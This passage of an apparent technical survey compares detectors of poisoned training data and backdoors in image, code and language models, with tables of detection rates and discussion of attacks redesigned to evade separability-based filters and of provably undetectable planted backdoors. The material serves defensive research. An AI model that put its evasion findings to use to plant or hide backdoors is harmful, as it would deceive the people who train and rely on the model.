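where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on m and the chosen false positive rate. For a rate of 1% and 30 references, the threshold lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With only three references, it lies about 8 above, because three scores are a poor guide to the spread.

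The method applies this threshold only to suspicious classes. It measures the size of the shared shift in each class and selects classes whose shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical deviation. Over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.7% of the poisoned images on average and flagged 2.0% of the clean ones. Without the class screening, it caught about as many poisoned images but flagged 47% of the clean ones. This happens because the direction is fitted to the training images, so even in a clean class it follows some chance pattern in them. The reference images were not used in the fitting, so they score lower.

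This problem probably remains within the selected class. If the method selected only the target class, 2.0% of all clean images would be about a fifth of the clean images in that class, far more than the intended 1%. However, the method removed nothing from the three unpoisoned datasets that Yang and colleagues tested, whereas SPECTRE always removes samples from one class. The method assumes a single target class, and an attack on many classes could raise the median enough to hide all the targeted classes.

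The cut-off for selecting a class may also need adjusting. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) identifies a trained model's target class as an outlier among the classes, but needs a different cut-off for each dataset. A defender with no known attack to test against has little basis for choosing that cut-off.

Image-caption pairs have no classes to screen. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks the pairs in five ways and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. It then chooses the removal share p that maximises p(c − 2), where c is the average count among the removed pairs minus the average among the rest. If c is 3 when p is 5% and 2.5 when p is 20%, the results are 0.05 and 0.10, so the method selects 20%. A later step can replace the selected pairs with another set, such as pairs that share unusual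 wording.

In one attack that poisoned 20% of the whole set, this method reduced attack success to 4.0%. Removing a fixed 5%, which could include at most a quarter of the poison, left it at 97.6%. But TraceGuard missed the poison at all four poisoning rates tested between 0% and 5%, where the rankings themselves failed. It also removed 5% to 10% of the data from unpoisoned single-source datasets and 20% from an unpoisoned mixed-source dataset. The rule always removes some data because it falls back on the smallest share it tests.

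### Measuring the result

Detection rate measures how a detector treats poisoned samples, and false positive rate measures how it treats clean ones. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and negative predictive value is the share of kept samples that are clean. Both depend on the poison rate.

Qi and colleagues poisoned 150 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 (0.3%), using a blended image as the trigger. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time. The table gives their rates and the image counts calculated from those rates and the removal budgets.

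| Measure | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.4% | 53.8% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Poisoned images removed | 145 | 81 |
| Clean images removed | about 80 | about 2,170 |
| Precision | 64% | 3.6% |
| Poisoned images left | 5 | 69 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.99% | 99.85% |
| Attack success after retraining | 5.7% | 58.6% |

Clean images outnumber poisoned ones by more than 300 to one, so even a small false positive rate discards many clean images. The same imbalance keeps the negative predictive value close to 100% even for a poor detector, and one that flagged nothing would still reach 99.7%.

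Most of the difference in false positives comes from the removal budgets. Spectral signatures removed 225 images from every class, whereas SPECTRE removed 225 from only the class it ranked most suspicious. If spectral signatures had been applied to only the target class, it would have removed the same 81 poisoned images and about 144 clean ones, for a precision of 36%. It would still have left 69 poisoned images, because choosing the right class does not improve the ranking of images within it.

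A high detection rate does not guarantee a safe model either. In the same experiments, spectral signatures caught 63.5% of the poison from a sample-specific attack, and attack success after retraining was 1.1%, but they caught 94.4% of the poison from a clean-label attack and attack success was still 40.8%. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison in one attack on image-caption data without reducing attack success. In a separate test of that attack, Li and colleagues removed only the poison that TraceGuard had detected, which left attack success at 79.0%. Removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

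### What predicts success on code models

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues) examined both the settings of spectral signatures and the measures used to judge them. The models tested summarise Python functions, and the attacker wanted them to describe any function containing a trigger as loading safely from disk. A fixed trigger was always the same piece of code, a grammatical trigger varied at random, and an adaptive trigger depended on the function around it. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the whole set was poisoned.

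The team tested 28 settings of the detector against each trigger at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, 252 combinations in all. The settings differed in the encoder, the share of data removed (10% or 15%) and the number of singular vectors, which are the directions of greatest variation. The original method uses only the first vector. The usual setting for code models is ten vectors and a budget of 1.5 times the poison rate.

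Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that the best settings lowered attack success by an average of 41.7 percentage points in those six. However, their figures show lower attack success in only five, because both settings reduced it to zero in the sixth. The gains also varied greatly. Against the grammatical trigger, the best setting reduced attack success from 100% to 4.3% at a poison rate of 5%, but only to 99.0% at a rate of 10%. The team identified the best settings by measuring attack success, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger.

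The table shows average attack success after cleaning, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Poison rate, whole set | 1 to 3 singular vectors | 10 to 50 singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

Using more vectors clearly helped at the lowest poison rate. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer vectors are better at higher rates, but those differences are well within the uncertainty. Ten or more vectors therefore seems a reasonable default when the poison rate is unknown.

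They also suggest that an unusually high test score can reveal heavy poisoning. If the test data come from the same contaminated source as the training data, a backdoored model will score well because it reproduces the attacker's summaries. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, the original model scored 17.7, while models trained with 10% poison scored about 26. With 1% poison the scores were between 17.4 and 19.5, so a small attack would be easy to miss with this comparison.

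The team then compared measures that might predict attack success without retraining a model for every setting. They defined "false positive rate" as the share of flagged samples that are clean (one minus precision), rather than the usual share of clean samples that are flagged. By their definition, spectral signatures in the CIFAR-10 example would have a false positive rate of 96.4% instead of 4.4%.

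Over all settings, the success of the defence had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the detection rate and 0.76 with negative predictive value, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, the correlations were about 0 and 0.57. Le and colleagues therefore recommend negative predictive value as a substitute for retraining.

Part of its advantage may come from combining results at different poison rates. If ρ is the poison rate, d the detection rate and q the share of data removed, then

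negative predictive value = 1 − ρ(1 − d)/(1 − q).

More poison lowers negative predictive value and also tends to make an attack harder to stop. But if a defender removes the same share of one dataset under every setting, the poison rate ρ and the share removed q are constant, so the settings rank in the same order by negative predictive value as by detection rate. The large gap between the two measures at a single poison rate is therefore hard to explain. Removing 15% instead of 10% only lowers 1 − q from 0.90 to 0.85.

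The team's smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, shows that negative predictive value cannot be used to certify a particular cleaned dataset. With the grammatical trigger at a 1% poison rate, negative predictive value was 99.9568% with both ten and 50 vectors, but attack success was 100% with ten vectors and 50% with 50 vectors. With the adaptive trigger and ten vectors, negative predictive value was slightly lower, at 99.9555%, but attack success was only 25%. The test does not refute the general correlation, because all its attack success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which may mean that the team had very few triggered test samples.

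The number of poisoned samples left is also useful, because a negative predictive value of 99.9% means ten poisoned samples among 10,000 kept, but 1,000 among a million. In the fine-tuning experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, backdoors commonly became effective at about 1,000 poisoned samples. All these measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so defenders can compute them only on test data they have poisoned themselves.

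### Checks after cleaning

With real data, the defender needs checks that do not rely on such knowledge. The first is to inspect flagged samples, since this requires no further training. In the CIFAR-10 example, a random selection of 20 images flagged by SPECTRE would contain about 13 poisoned ones, while 20 flagged by spectral signatures would contain fewer than one on average. If many flagged samples share a sticker or phrase, it may be the trigger.

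Finding no such pattern is weak evidence of safety. *WaNet* (2021), which introduced a warping attack, showed traffic-sign images to 40 people who had learned how the attack worked. They misjudged 38.6% of the altered images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five and did no better than chance. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three experienced programmers easily recognised fixed and grammatical triggers but identified few samples with the adaptive trigger (4.45%, according to Le and colleagues).

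The next step is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. Repairing the existing model, for example by relabelling the flagged samples, takes less computation but may leave traces of the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows that an attacker can reactivate backdoors in repaired models even when the attack success rate after the repair is very low.

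A defender who knows the trigger can measure the retrained model's attack success rate and compare it with a baseline. One baseline is a model trained only on clean data. In one test by Tran and colleagues, such a model assigned 8.0% of triggered images to the target class, so the 8.3% measured after cleaning did not mean the defense had failed. Another baseline is a model retrained after removing the same number of samples at random from each class. When Yang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, attack success was 93.6%, compared with 0.5% after their own filter. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can only run detectors on the retrained model, and they may again miss poison that went undetected the first time.

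The defender should then measure clean accuracy for each class, because the overall figure can hide a large loss in one class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, repaired a backdoored model with 100 classes. Attack success fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three runs. On its own, a 25-point loss in one of 100 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points. Checking only the target class is not enough, because in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, it was not the worst affected in any run.

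Song and colleagues studied repaired models, but filtering can also harm particular classes. Removing 375 images from a class discards 7.5% of it if the class has 5,000 images, and all of it if the class has 375. After filtering with Yang and colleagues' method, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than after removing exactly the poisoned images, while overall accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

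Clean accuracy is weak evidence of whether the backdoor remains. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model during fine-tuning. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every number of poisoned examples tested, including 50, where the backdoor was fully established.

If inspection has suggested a trigger, the defender can add it to clean test samples from other classes and count how many the retrained model assigns to the suspected target class. The same test on a model trained before cleaning shows whether the pattern ever worked. Arbitrary patches are no substitute for a suspected trigger. In a user study for *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), people using an interactive tool built effective triggers for poisoned models, while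 randomly cropped patches failed. Even a carefully recovered pattern may be incomplete or only one of several triggers, so the retrained model may still have a backdoor if the pattern fails.

Finally, the defender should repeat the retraining and tests with other random seeds. Filtering often leaves a few poisoned samples, and whether they create a backdoor can depend on the seed. In the adapter experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor reliably from 23 or more poisoned examples (about 4.2% of the training set). With fewer, attack success varied widely between seeds. If the remaining poison created a backdoor in a third of training runs, there would be a 67% chance of finding no backdoor in a single run, and a 30% chance of finding none in three independent runs.

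Extra runs reveal a backdoor only if the defender has the right trigger to test. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still repeat the detection step with different seeds and inspect samples that only some runs flag, but poison that every run misses will stay in the data.

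## Which attacks each detector catches

In their study of latent separability, Qi and colleagues tested four representation-based detectors on CIFAR-10 against six ordinary attacks, each with 150 poisoned images. Most published detection rates come from researchers presenting their own detector, but Qi and colleagues were presenting new attacks, so they had little reason to favour one existing detector over another.

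### Six attacks and four detectors

The 150 images are 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Qi and colleagues averaged every result over three runs. Because data augmentation can change detection a good deal, they trained models with and without it. They reported whichever result was better for the detector, so their figures are upper bounds.

The table gives the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate. The sample-specific and input-aware attacks both give each image its own trigger, and the input-aware triggers are easier to see.

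| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 98.0% / 4.2% | 100% / 7.1% | 99.1% / 3.5% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Blended | 53.8% / 4.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 96.4% / 0.2% |
| Sample-specific (ISSBA) | 63.5% / 4.3% | 0% / 0% | 91.8% / 0.9% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Input-aware (Dynamic) | 87.8% / 4.3% | 30.6% / 5.3% | 62.9% / 0% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% / 4.2% | 33.3% / 1.0% | 66.7% / 4.0% | 100% / 0.2% |
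| Source-specific | 62.9% / 4.3% | 33.1% / 5.4% | 100% / 4.9% | 100% / 0.2% |

All four detectors work well against a fixed patch, so testing only this attack is a poor way to compare them. Only SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison in every attack. It had an advantage over activation clustering and SCAn because Qi and colleagues based its removal budget on the true number of poisoned images. Spectral signatures had the same advantage and still missed almost half of the blended images. On unpoisoned data, spectral signatures discarded 15.0% of the images and SPECTRE 1.5%, while the other two discarded none.

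Several averages for activation clustering and SCAn are close to 33% or 67%, as they would be if the detector caught all the poisoned data in one or two of the three runs and none in the rest. The attack success rates after retraining fit this explanation. The clean-label attack succeeded 93.6% of the time without a defence and 62.2% after activation clustering. If activation clustering had no effect in two runs and stopped the attack completely in the third, the average would be 62.4%. A defender who runs activation clustering once against this attack should therefore expect it to catch either all the poisoned data or none, and more likely none.

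Whether an attack survives depends on more than the detection rate. The source-specific attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time after filtering by spectral signatures.

### What makes a trigger easy to find

Part of the pattern comes from how strongly the model responds to the trigger. Qi and colleagues used the true labels to measure the separation between clean and poisoned images with the silhouette score. It was 0.47 for the fixed patch, between 0.39 and 0.44 for the input-aware, clean-label and sample-specific attacks, 0.29 for the source-specific attack and 0.26 for the blended attack. The detection rates of spectral signatures follow almost the same order. The blended attack, whose trigger was a picture at 20% opacity, is one of the oldest, but it was harder to detect than several attacks that researchers consider more advanced.

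Giving each image its own trigger removes the fixed pattern from the pixels, but the triggered images' representations still have much in common because the model has to assign them all to one class. SPECTRE found almost all of these images. Weaker detectors do worse when triggers vary. When Qi and colleagues used several different patches instead of one, detection by activation clustering fell from 100% to 0% and by spectral signatures from 98.0% to 62.7%, while SCAn still caught 92.0% and SPECTRE 94.7%. The patches also differed from the single patch in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole drop.

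At these low poisoning rates, adding more poisoned images usually makes detection easier. Doubling their number to 300 changed detection rates as follows.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 53.8% → 67.0% | 0% → 85.3% | 0% → 94.7% | 96.4% → 98.7% |
| Sample-specific | 63.5% → 19.3% | 0% → 0% | 91.8% → 97.0% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Input-aware | 87.8% → 72.3% | 30.6% → 95.7% | 62.9% → 96.3% | 99.8% → 100% |
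| Clean-label | 94.4% → 100% | 33.3% → 100% | 66.7% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The improvement in activation clustering agrees with the earlier simplified k-means calculation. When the poisoned share of the class rises from 2.9% to 5.7%, the distance at which k-means separates the poison falls from about 4.8 to 3.5 standard deviations. The two declines for spectral signatures contradict the theory, and Qi and colleagues do not explain them.

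All four detectors caught more of the clean-label poison than of the blended poison, even though clean-label poison already belongs to the target class and so should be harder to tell apart. In this clean-label attack, the attacker also disturbs the image's natural features, which makes the model rely more on the trigger. Correct labels are a more serious obstacle for exclusionary reclassification, as described earlier.

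### Warping, frequency and rotation triggers

Researchers who introduce an attack have a reason to show that defences fail against it, so their tests should be read with the same caution as tests by a detector's inventors. They also often assume an attacker with more control. *WaNet*, which introduced the warping trigger, assumes that the attacker trains the model and hands it over, so the paper does not test defences that filter training data.

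A frequency-domain trigger slightly changes the strength of certain regular patterns of light and dark across the whole image. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), Hammoud and Ghanem designed one that succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the whole training set poisoned. They report that it evades several defences, but the three they discuss most examine or repair a model that has already been trained. Compressing the images or passing them through an autoencoder disabled the trigger, unless the attacker had prepared for this.

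Wu and colleagues tested spectral signatures, activation clustering, STRIP and a method that reconstructs triggers against their own rotation-trigger attack. None gave consistent protection. Spectral signatures and activation clustering sometimes worked very well and sometimes found nothing, depending only on the random seed. Qi and colleagues found similar inconsistency with activation clustering, so it may have more to do with the small amount of poison than with rotation.

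Yang and colleagues, who introduced the SCR detector, ran a broader comparison that includes warping and frequency triggers. They averaged ten runs for each setting and gave most methods 30 clean images per class. They also gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. The table shows detection rates for ten of their twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with poison rates measured over the whole training set. The last row shows the average false positive rate across all twelve attacks. A zero for SCAn means it did not identify the poisoned class.

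| Attack | SPECTRE | SCAn | Beatrix | AGPD | Confusion training | PSBD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (1%) | 94.8% | 0% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 95.2% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Blended (1%) | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Frequency-domain (5%) | 95.3% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warping (5%) | 53.6% | 90.0% | 58.4% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
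| Sample-specific (5%) | 80.4% | 95.9% | 87.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Source-specific (2%) | 91.8% | 0% | 46.5% | 95.2% | 82.7% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label, patch (1%) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Clean-label, wave (1%) | 99.8% | 0% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.4% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Clean-label, image attribute (1%) | 97.0% | 0% | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Blended, designed to reduce separation (1%) | 83.4% | 0% | 40.8% | 97.0% | 0% | 90.4% | 98.6% |
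| False positive rate | 3.1% | 0% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 19.9% | 2.0% |

The frequency-domain trigger was among the easiest to detect, although people can hardly see it. A trigger's visibility to people is evidently a poor guide to its effect on the representations. Warping was harder to detect, especially for SPECTRE and Beatrix. SPECTRE's detection rate for warping ranged from 1.0% to 95.1% across four comparisons on CIFAR-10, so no single figure is very reliable.

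Two results conflict with earlier ones. SCAn was designed largely for source-specific attacks, and Qi and colleagues found that it caught all the poison from such attacks, but here it missed the class altogether. In its inventors' tests, AGPD caught 99.8% of the poison in one clean-label attack, but here it caught none in two of the three clean-label attacks. Yang and colleagues' own detector ranks first in most rows, but no independent test of it is available for comparison.

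All of these attacks use a trigger. For targeted poisoning without a trigger, the best evidence is still the test by Peri and colleagues described earlier. A vote among neighbours removed nearly all the poison, while distance from the class average missed half of it in one attack. A small set of poisoned images close to one chosen target need not form an outlying group within their own class, so good results against backdoors don't show that a detector will catch this kind of poisoning.

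### Attacks designed to reduce the separation

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks, one blended and one using patches, that weaken the link the model learns between the trigger and the target label. The table compares each with its ordinary version, again with 150 poisoned images carrying the target label.

| Measure | Blended, ordinary | Blended, redesigned | Patch, ordinary | Patch, redesigned |
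|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Detected by spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Detected by activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Detected by SCAn | 0% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Detected by SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Attack success, no defence | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE | 5.7% | 69.0% | 0.8% | 94.8% |

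Using less poison would not have achieved this. With only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still caught 84.0% of the ordinary blended poison, and the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time after retraining.

The redesigned blended attack was less successful when it evaded SPECTRE. Versions that SPECTRE missed completely succeeded at most 74.1% of the time, while versions that succeeded 83.9% to 89.0% of the time had 37% to 67% of their poisoned images caught. The redesigned attacks also became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. This may partly explain why SPECTRE caught 83.4% of the redesigned blended poison in Yang and colleagues' test, which used about 500 images. Giving SPECTRE the target class must also have helped.

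When Qi and colleagues used the true clean and poisoned labels to fit the best straight boundary between the two groups' representations, the groups still had different distributions. A defender does not have those labels, but the result means that a better detector could use the remaining difference. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, AGPD, PSBD and SCR all caught at least 90% of the redesigned blended poison. Confusion training caught none of it there but had caught at least 96% in its inventors' tests, possibly because those tests used 2,000 clean images rather than 300.

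An attack that escapes a filter on the training data can still be detected when someone uses it. At a false positive rate of 10%, STRIP caught only 21.3% of the redesigned patch poison in the training set but 99.9% of the triggered test images. Attackers can use fainter triggers in test images to avoid detection, but the attack then succeeds less often. With the trigger that STRIP missed most often, detection fell to 5.3% and attack success to 25.6%.

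Ordinary training therefore often produces latent separability but does not guarantee it. Qi and colleagues ask defence designers to be cautious about relying on it. Khaddaj and colleagues describe assuming separability as effective against a broad range of attacks but vulnerable to an attacker who knows what kind of defence to expect. If a filter based on separability finds a clear second group, that is good evidence of something unusual in the data. Finding no such group makes a careless attacker less likely but hardly changes the chance of a careful one.

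### How the rankings change with the data

SPECTRE's lead on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the German traffic signs. Qi and colleagues tested four ordinary attacks on the signs, and SPECTRE caught all of the fixed-patch poison but none of the blended, input-aware or source-specific poison. Spectral signatures caught between 70.9% and 100% of the poison, but also flagged 18% to 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE cleans only one class, so it would catch exactly 0% if it chose the wrong one of the 43. Spectral signatures avoid this mistake by cleaning every class.

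On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the ranking of detectors changed again. SPECTRE caught all the poison in a blended attack and a patch attack, while activation clustering and SCAn caught none, even in the patch attack. Detection also depends on the network. Spectral signatures caught 13.3% of the redesigned blended poison with ResNet-20, 59.3% with VGG-16 and 3.3% with MobileNet-V2.

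Yang and colleagues ran nine of their attacks on three datasets. The table shows average detection rates over those nine attacks, followed by false positive rates. SAM-Beatrix is a version of Beatrix that first uses a training method to amplify backdoor-related activations.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 88.2% / 0.5% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
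| PSBD | 86.3% / 19.1% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| AGPD | 83.8% / 0.4% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 80.8% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
| Beatrix | 75.6% / 4.0% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| Confusion training | 74.8% / 3.1% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| SCAn | 42.5% / 0% | 65.9% / 0% | 65.7% / 0% |
| SCR | 99.6% / 2.2% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

Excluding SCR, a different detector ranks first on each dataset. Results vary widely between datasets even when the trigger is a fixed patch. AGPD caught 70.8% of samples with that patch on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 99.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

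Part of the change comes from the number of classes. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, so a 1% poison rate puts 1,000 poisoned images into a class with about 500 clean ones. Against a fixed patch at that rate, SPECTRE caught 50.8% of the poisoned images (508) and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the clean ones (about 495), or nearly every clean image in the target class. SPECTRE ranked these clean images as suspicious because they were the minority in that class.

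On CIFAR-100, poisoning 5% of the training set puts 2,500 poisoned images in the target class alongside about 500 clean ones. SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the images poisoned with a fixed patch, but removing 2,500 images from that class at random would catch about 83%. Such tests are weak evidence of how a detector would do against a small attack, and a defender could notice an attack of this size by counting the images in each class.

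Real datasets often have classes of very different sizes, which makes counting labels less useful. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made CIFAR-10 unbalanced by shrinking nine of its ten classes, then relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as the large one. Their detector, RPP, adds random noise to each image and flags those whose predicted probabilities hardly change. The table gives detection rates averaged over ten attacks, calculated from their results. The ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

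| Detector | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 42.6% | 24.0% |
| Activation clustering | 37.0% | 14.8% |
| STRIP | 51.2% | 24.3% |
| ASSET | 62.2% | 8.0% |
| Confusion training | 74.8% | 3.7% |
| RPP | 91.2% | 71.3% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to detectors' reliance on statistics of whole classes, which the large class dominates and the small ones make noisy. The training sets also shrank as the imbalance grew, so some of the decline may come from having fewer images. The same number of poisoned samples also produced a stronger backdoor in unbalanced data. Defenders with rare classes should expect worse results than those published for balanced data. RPP's robustness comes with a false positive rate of about 13% at the higher ratio.

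*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison, reports attack success after the whole defence instead of detection rates. It tested 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poison rates, on four datasets and four types of network. Most defences eliminated fixed-patch backdoors easily, while the blended attack remained strong on all four datasets, which agrees with what Qi and colleagues found for the weaker detectors. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets of smaller images.

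After filtering with activation clustering or spectral signatures, attack success on CIFAR-10 mostly rose as the poison rate increased from 0.1% to 10% of the whole training set. This is compatible with the finding that more poison is easier to detect, because a filter can catch a larger share of the poisoned images and still leave more of them behind when there are more to begin with. At the 10% rate, half of the target class is poison. Attack success also rose with the poison rate when no defence was used, so part of the trend may be unrelated to the filters.

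Given these reversals, it makes more sense for defenders to test detectors on their own data than to pick the top-ranked one from a published table. They can plant several known attacks in a copy of the data, at the poisoning rates they fear, and measure which detector finds them. The blended attack is a better test than the fixed patch because it is simple to set up and separates good detectors from poor ones.

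### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only some of the data can make clean and poisoned representations completely indistinguishable. They note that attackers who control the whole training process have already done so. The mathematical proofs sometimes cited as showing that backdoor detection is impossible in general also apply to attackers who control the whole training process, not to those who control only some of the data.

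*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

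"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of result, both under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, the technique that proves who sent a message. Someone who can only query the original and backdoored models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The second kind of backdoor is undetectable even to someone who sees all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer whose features are random. Under these assumptions, spectral methods and every other efficient test must fail against the second kind.

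In the second kind, the company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The data contain no poison, so a poisoned-sample detector has nothing to find. Defenders who train the model themselves choose the random numbers, which rules this attack out. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because it leaves traces that can be found with spectral signatures. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) similarly contrasts poisoning, which affects a model only indirectly, with direct changes to its weights.

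*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the proofs to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Backdoored and honest models are distributed so similarly that even unlimited computing power gives only a small advantage in telling them apart. Whoever holds the backdoor's secret can find, for any input, a different input to which the model gives almost the same output, so the secret is not a trigger in the usual sense.

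Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of the 2022 backdoor constructions is undetectable but gives its owner no special power. An efficient algorithm can find more powerful changes to an input without the key than the key provides.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule through the labels of poisoned samples alone if the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples. If training on the poisoned samples teaches the model the rule, then the training procedure is itself a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule.

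Kaneko compared two rules based on a secret key in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attack success and the defender's reconstruction improved together under the learnable rule, but both stayed at chance under the rule designed to be cryptographically hard.

This proof does not produce a detector, because the defender needs a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, and someone checking a new dataset doesn't have one. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised for a secret rule, and it concerns recovering that rule rather than finding the poisoned samples.

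## Filtering the training data of language models

Most of the detectors described so far compare samples that share a label. Chatbots learn from prompts with free-form answers, which have no labels and are nearly all different, so a defender cannot pick out one class and look for a second group inside it. A pretraining corpus can also hold more than a hundred million documents, too many to compare in pairs. And the attacker may plant an attitude, such as a fondness for a politician, that slightly biases many answers instead of producing a particular wrong one.

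Researchers first carried the image methods over to text classifiers, where labels still exist.

### Text classifiers

CUBE, a detector from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, closely resembles activation clustering.

1. Train the classifier on the suspect data and record each text's last hidden state, which is its representation at the last hidden layer.
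2. Compress the hidden states to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together, and cluster them with HDBSCAN.
3. For each label, keep only the largest cluster and discard everything else.

HDBSCAN can leave a clean class whole instead of splitting it in two. On unpoisoned data, CUBE lowered accuracy only from 91.1% to 90.7%.

The main test used the language model BERT and SST-2, a set of 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The attacker poisoned 10% of the whole set, choosing sentences at random from both classes. If the classes were equally large, poisoned sentences made up about 18% of the target class. The table shows attack success, and its last column gives the result of removing exactly the poisoned sentences.

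| Trigger | No defence | After CUBE | After perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Even a clean model misclassifies some triggered sentences, because inserting a trigger into a sentence or rewriting it can make it harder to classify. CUBE therefore came close to the best possible result. Four other defences left attack success rates above 81% for the structure and style triggers. Cui and colleagues attribute this to those defences searching for suspicious words, which these triggers do not contain.

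CUBE did much worse when poison was rare. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), which introduces its own attack, the poison rate on SST-2 was 0.3%, or about 21 sentences if the rate refers to the whole set. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by only 2 to 6 percentage points, and the strongest attack still worked 92.2% of the time. Poisoned sentences this rare may not form their own cluster, in which case they stay in the large cluster that CUBE keeps.

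### What happens without labels

A generative model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the answer, rather than one score per class as a text classifier does. Defences that use class scores, such as STRIP, therefore cannot be applied directly. Hidden states can still be clustered, but there are no classes within which to compare samples.

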